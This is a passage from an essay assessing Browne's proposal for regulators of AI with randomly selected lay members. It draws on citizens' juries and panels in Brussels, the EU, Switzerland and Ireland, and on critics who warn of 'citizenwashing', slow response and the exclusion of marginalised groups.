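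Aytac, a political theorist at Utrecht University, makes a related proposal in *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*. Citizen Boards of Governance, made up of randomly selected citizens, would have authority over the algorithms of large online platforms. Aytac prefers them to ordinary state regulation because they would check the companies without giving governments too much power. Their distance from government would make it harder for ministers to pressure them once they existed. But a platform is unlikely to obey a board unless the law compels it to, so the boards would need a willing legislature at the start, as Browne's regulators would.

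### Who would inform the lay members?

Even a well-protected body could come to depend on the industry for its facts. Information capture already threatens professional regulators, and people without technical training seem more vulnerable to it. *Criteria for a representative citizens’ assembly (2019)*, a post on the blog Equality by Lot, considers a jury that hears advocates for and against a proposal, then votes without discussion. Such a jury might reflect the public's views accurately, but it would be "entirely at the mercy" of what the advocates chose to tell it.

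Bagg, a political theorist who supports the use of lotteries, argues that training the members does not solve the problem. He says any thorough education would give facilitators and politically skilled elites so many chances to manipulate the members that the benefits of choosing them at random would be lost. He would rather have randomly chosen citizens check corruption by judging narrow questions that need little preparation. Such a panel might decide whether an official had favoured a company, but it would not write the rules for the industry.

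This is awkward for Browne, because structural speculation is about the broadest question a regulator can face. The housing case suggests a partial answer. The lay member needed no knowledge of software to ask whether there would still be another landlord to try, and the staff learned from her question which figures to demand. A regulator can reduce its dependence further with the power to compel disclosure, auditors to check what it receives and money to commission research from people the industry does not pay. Lay members should also be able to call their own witnesses, since whoever chooses the experts strongly influences the result.

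Length of service is harder to get right. Someone who serves for six months will rely heavily on the staff, while someone who serves for six years will understand the industry much better but will have had time to make friends in it and perhaps to think about a job there. Overlapping terms of two or three years would let experienced members help new ones without staying long enough to become insiders. Even then, newcomers would learn the work partly from colleagues and staff whose outlook the industry may already have shaped.

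## Does citizen deliberation work for AI, and what do its critics say?

Nobody has yet built the kind of regulator Browne wants, so whether lay members would resist the AI industry better than experts do has not been tested directly. The nearest evidence comes from citizens' juries and panels, which met for a few days and gave non-binding advice. These trials can show whether people without technical training are able to think usefully about AI, but not whether they could regulate it for years under pressure from companies.

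An early trial took place in Britain in November 2023, when the campaign group Connected by Data held a People's Panel on AI while governments met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. The group recruited 12 people, and 11 took part. They attended public events on the fringe of the summit and then wrote recommendations. Eleven people are too few to represent a country, and the government had no duty to reply to them.

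### Nine jurors and an electricity shortage

A later jury in Brussels had a narrower task. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) describe how they and their colleagues asked residents to consider an imaginary AI system that would share out electricity during a brownout, when there is not enough for everyone. The system had no data, model or plan for its use.

About 100 people came forward after campaigns online and in the street, and the organisers used a lottery to pick a balanced group of 20. They paid the jurors and held three eight-hour sessions at weekends. Fourteen people came to the first session, 12 to the second and nine to the last.

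A computer scientist and a legal scholar briefed the jurors, who then wrote short stories about life with the system and illustrated them with an image generator. In one exercise they had to decide which of two fictional households should have priority for power. They finished with seven principles for the system:

- guarantee everyone's primary needs
- redistribute in favour of disadvantaged people
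- cut nobody off without first validating the situation
- exclude data that would lead to discrimination
- collect as little data as possible
- let outsiders audit the algorithms, with explanations in ordinary language
- take users' objections into account

Pop Stefanija and Heyman were disappointed with this list, which they thought resembled the abstract principles that experts usually write. That seems a little harsh, since a regulator could make the rule on validation a condition of a licence. The jurors also repeatedly asked what data the system would use and how it would reach decisions. The organisers couldn't tell them because there was no system, but a regulator could make a company answer.

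The organisers had told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether to use AI for this purpose at all. One juror complained in a questionnaire that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". This is encouraging for Browne, because the juror raised a structural question that the organisers had tried to exclude. But this was only one juror, from a group of volunteers, some of whom already had an interest in AI.

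The jury's size matters as well. A simple random draw of nine people would have about a 39 per cent chance (0.9 to the ninth power) of including nobody from a group that makes up a tenth of the population. With 100 people, the chance would be about 1 in 38,000. A regulator's board is much closer in size to the jury than to a full assembly, so Browne could not count on a lottery alone to make her lay members a cross-section of the public.

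### Two panels on European technology policy

The European Commission, which has far more money than a university project, has held citizens' panels since 2022. One was on virtual worlds, the computer-generated environments often called the metaverse. For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) observed all of that panel's sessions, along with those of a 2024 panel on AI that the Belgian government ran during its presidency of the EU Council.

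| | Virtual worlds | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | European Commission | Belgian government |
| Members | 150 people from across the EU | 60 Belgians |
| Meetings | Three weekends, February to April 2023 | Three weekends, February to April 2024 |
| Result | 23 recommendations | Nine key messages with broad "visions" |

The Commission asked its panel what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", a question that took for granted that Europe should develop them. Members watched a promotional video from the carmaker Renault without hearing a critical view of it. Some of their questions went unanswered until the end of the first weekend, when experts shared the stage with an improvised comedy act. One member was still asking for a definition of the metaverse in the last working session.

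More than a quarter of the recommendations were about research, innovation and the labour market. Only one mentioned penalties for companies, and only one mentioned binding legislation. When the Commission published its strategy on virtual worlds that July, it acknowledged the panel but used the recommendations mainly where they supported its own arguments.

The Belgian panel on AI met after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, too late to influence the main law. Its organisers hoped it would inspire the EU's priorities for 2024 to 2029. The organisers thought the members had become too critical of AI in the early sessions and changed the experts for the last session to "re-balance" this. The final texts mentioned risks and concerns 14 times, but the economic proposals were mostly about private investment, low taxes and partnerships with business.

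Petit and Oleart call both panels "citizenwashing", meaning that the authorities created an appearance of public support for policies they had already chosen. They have good evidence that the organisers narrowed the questions and favoured certain experts. Their evidence that this caused the business-friendly results is weaker, because there was no comparable panel with different experts. The participants might have reached similar results anyway, since people can worry about AI and still want Europe to have an AI industry.

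### What newer assemblies add

Some organisers have since recruited more carefully. In French-speaking Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* combined a survey of 734 residents with the deliberations of 40 randomly selected citizens, who made 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and human control. The Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, reports that recruitment started from 7,000 addresses that the Federal Statistical Office had drawn at random, so it did not depend on people noticing an advertisement. People who were invited could still decline.

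In Ireland, a jury of 24 people considered AI in healthcare between September and December 2024. They made 25 recommendations and called for strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). In June 2026, a parliamentary committee recommended a larger body, a full citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

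Brussels has come closest to creating a lasting institution. About 65 residents were due to meet in autumn 2026 for the region's fourth climate assembly, which would focus on responsible digital technology (Hannaert 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). They can make recommendations to the regional government but cannot regulate anyone.

British ministers have tried the method on digital identity, a related subject. Martin (2026) reports in *From 'Andy For Us' To 'Andy By Us'* that they invited 100 randomly selected people to contribute to a consultation after their first announcement provoked a backlash. Ian Murray, the minister responsible, said members could feed their anxieties into the policy even if they still disagreed with it at the end. That is plausible, but Murray was not a neutral judge, and he did not name any change the government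 had made because of them.

Together, the trials give modest support to Browne's claim that lay people have something to contribute on AI, but much less reason to think that governments will act on their contributions.

### Criticism of Browne's own account

Browne's 2025 book seems to have attracted little published criticism so far. Besides Bertelli's endorsement, the publisher prints one from John Dunn, an emeritus professor at Cambridge, who praises Browne for showing how to "reconstruct and revitalize a state institution". Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so neither is strong evidence that her argument is sound.

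The closest thing to direct criticism is in Jugov's review of the earlier volume on structural injustice. Jugov calls Browne's chapter excellent but worries about Young's position, which Browne defends. *What Is Structural Injustice?* warns that if states and political elites get a "free pass" for responsibilities they neglected in the past, they may have less incentive to act on them in future.

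As with McKeown's criticism, Browne could answer that such a failure falls under the liability model. A standing regulator would also make these failures easier to trace. If its members publicly advised a ministry to protect tenants and found a year later that it had done nothing, they would know who had ignored the advice. A one-off assembly could not follow up its advice. Jugov's worry is therefore a better argument against relying on temporary assemblies than against Browne's proposal.

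The review also cites the philosopher David Estlund for the view that an injustice gives people a grievance only if we can identify some culprits. If Estlund is right, Browne may be using the wrong word for what happens to Sandy. Her regulator could still be justified, because public authorities often act without needing a grievance. A highways department can redesign a dangerous junction without deciding whether the drivers who crashed there were wronged. But Browne would then have to defend lay regulation as good policy, and her case would lose some of the urgency of a claim of injustice.

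### Too slow for an emergency?

Citizens' assemblies take months to set up and usually meet at weekends, so they are too slow to respond to an AI system that can fail in an afternoon. If a program that ranks hospital patients by urgency suddenly starts putting people with chest pain at the back of the queue, engineers have to find the fault and officials have to decide at once whether to switch the program off. Telling a large assembly how the system failed could also help someone attack other hospitals' systems.

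These are good reasons to keep an assembly out of the emergency itself, but lay people could still set limits for it in advance. They might let officials suspend a medical system for up to three days, then require a public explanation. Afterwards they could judge whether the officials had kept to those limits. The Brussels jurors set a similar limit when they ruled that the electricity system must not cut anyone off without validation.

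The complaint about speed applies less to a standing regulator, because its technical staff can act on the board's behalf. The board's members would still depend on those staff to explain what went wrong. Secrecy would be a particular difficulty for Browne's proposal, because she wants to broadcast proceedings live and the board could not safely broadcast a discussion of an unrepaired weakness. It would need some closed meetings, and the public would have to place more trust in the lay members during those meetings because it could not watch them.

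### Mass politics and the ownership of AI

Petit and Oleart take a more basic objection from the political philosopher Cristina Lafont. The members of a mini-public learn about an issue and may change their minds, but the rest of the population doesn't hear the speakers or take part in the discussion. If the government follows the members' advice, it asks everyone else to defer to them blindly. Lafont calls this a shortcut and writes that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many".

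An assembly treats its members as individuals and tends to leave out trade unions, parties and campaign groups, which can keep pressing a government after the assembly ends. Petit and Oleart found that neither panel gave much attention to the companies that own the technology and profit from it.

One reply is that an assembly can feed into mass politics instead of replacing it, as Ireland's did when its advice on abortion led to a referendum. That reply doesn't work for Browne's regulator, which would make binding decisions without a popular vote, so Lafont's objection applies more strongly to it than to an advisory assembly. But the public already defers to regulators made up of experts and ministers' appointees, usually without watching them work. A lay board that broadcast its reasoning would require no more deference than they do, and perhaps slightly less.

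I would not expect either kind of body to change who owns AI.

 

A regulator could make companies disclose more or attach conditions to a licence, but breaking up a dominant firm or taxing its profits is the job of legislatures and competition authorities. Unions and campaigners would still have to press for those measures, and a government might use a lay board as an excuse to ignore them.

### Who writes the question?

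A panel's organisers strongly influence what it concludes. Missions Publiques, a French public participation consultancy, had lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology before the one on virtual worlds. It then helped run the virtual worlds panel and the Belgian one. Such consultancies have useful experience, but they also have a commercial interest in keeping their clients.

Politicians have their own reasons for holding assemblies. Martin quotes Josh Simons saying in 2024 that an assembly matters much more for the political opportunities it gives politicians than for any lasting legitimacy it gives a policy. Simons later oversaw the digital identity policy as a minister.

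However, organisers do not always get the answer that suits them. The Irish Platform for Patient Organisations, Science and Industry organised the Irish health jury. Its name suggests some closeness to business, yet the jurors asked for strong regulation. An organiser can also reduce its own influence by letting members rewrite the question and call extra witnesses.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a more drastic remedy, a global citizens' assembly independent of national governments and the leading AI companies. That independence would protect the assembly's agenda, but no company would have to follow its decisions.

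Browne's regulator would have legal powers, but in return it would depend partly on the state. Its members could choose their own subjects, hire their own staff and revisit questions that an earlier meeting had handled badly. The criticism about consultancies therefore applies mostly to one-off assemblies. But ministers would still write the regulator's legal remit, and a remit limited to product safety could exclude structural questions more effectively than any facilitator could.

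### A right to contest decisions

Petit and Oleart argue that deliberation means little unless people can openly contest what the authorities are doing. In the Belgian panel, a member pointed out that Ukraine had often come up in a discussion of military AI, but Israel's use of the technology against Palestinians had not. A moderator interrupted and moved on to someone else. Organisers who want consensus can easily start to treat disagreement as a nuisance.

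The best reply for an advisory assembly is that its critics can still campaign against its advice, because nothing has yet been decided. A regulator's decisions take effect, so people outside it need a way to challenge them. They could go to court, but British judges mainly consider whether a regulator's decision was lawful and would not normally reassess its members' predictions about the housing market.

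Individual appeals are also a poor fit for harm that has no clear culprit. The "super-complaint" in British competition law is a better model. It lets approved consumer groups complain about a market feature that appears to be significantly harming consumers, without having to accuse a particular firm. The authority must respond within 90 days. If tenants' groups and trade unions had a similar right, they could make Browne's regulator look at a harm its members had missed. Browne's proposal needs something like this more than an advisory assembly does.

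### Can participation add to the injustice?

In *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, Lin starts from Young's theory, as Browne does, but is more cautious about participation. Lin treats algorithmic injustice as a form of structural injustice. Calling a process democratic does not remove the inequalities behind it, and may help hide them. Lin calls this "democracy washing" and notes that technology companies are among those who like to talk about democratising AI. Meta, for example, has held its own deliberative forums with Stanford University.

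Lin finds mini-publics promising, partly because moderators can reduce the influence of more powerful members. The doubts are about who chooses the questions and whether governments and companies follow the answers only when it suits them. Lin is more worried about simple majority voting, which can shut out people who are already marginalised.

That last point applies to a lay board. A group that makes up a tenth of the population would proportionally get one or two seats on a board of 15, and the other members could outvote it every time. Browne could respond by giving extra seats to people a technology is especially likely to affect, or by requiring more than a bare majority to approve a system over their objections. Both measures would make the board less representative in the ordinary sense, but they would suit its purpose better.

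Escobar and Bua (2025) cite a harsher criticism from Parvin, who argues that reformers should reject participatory practices because they are hopeless against social and economic inequality. This is apparently the same Parvin who is writing *Lay Governance* with Browne. People with insecure jobs or children to look after find it harder to give up their weekends, so participation can give more say to those who are already comfortable.

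Escobar and Bua are cautiously optimistic but insist that such reforms must be able to change things. Browne's regulator would be better able to do that than an assembly, and it could pay a small number of lay members properly instead of relying on thousands of volunteers.
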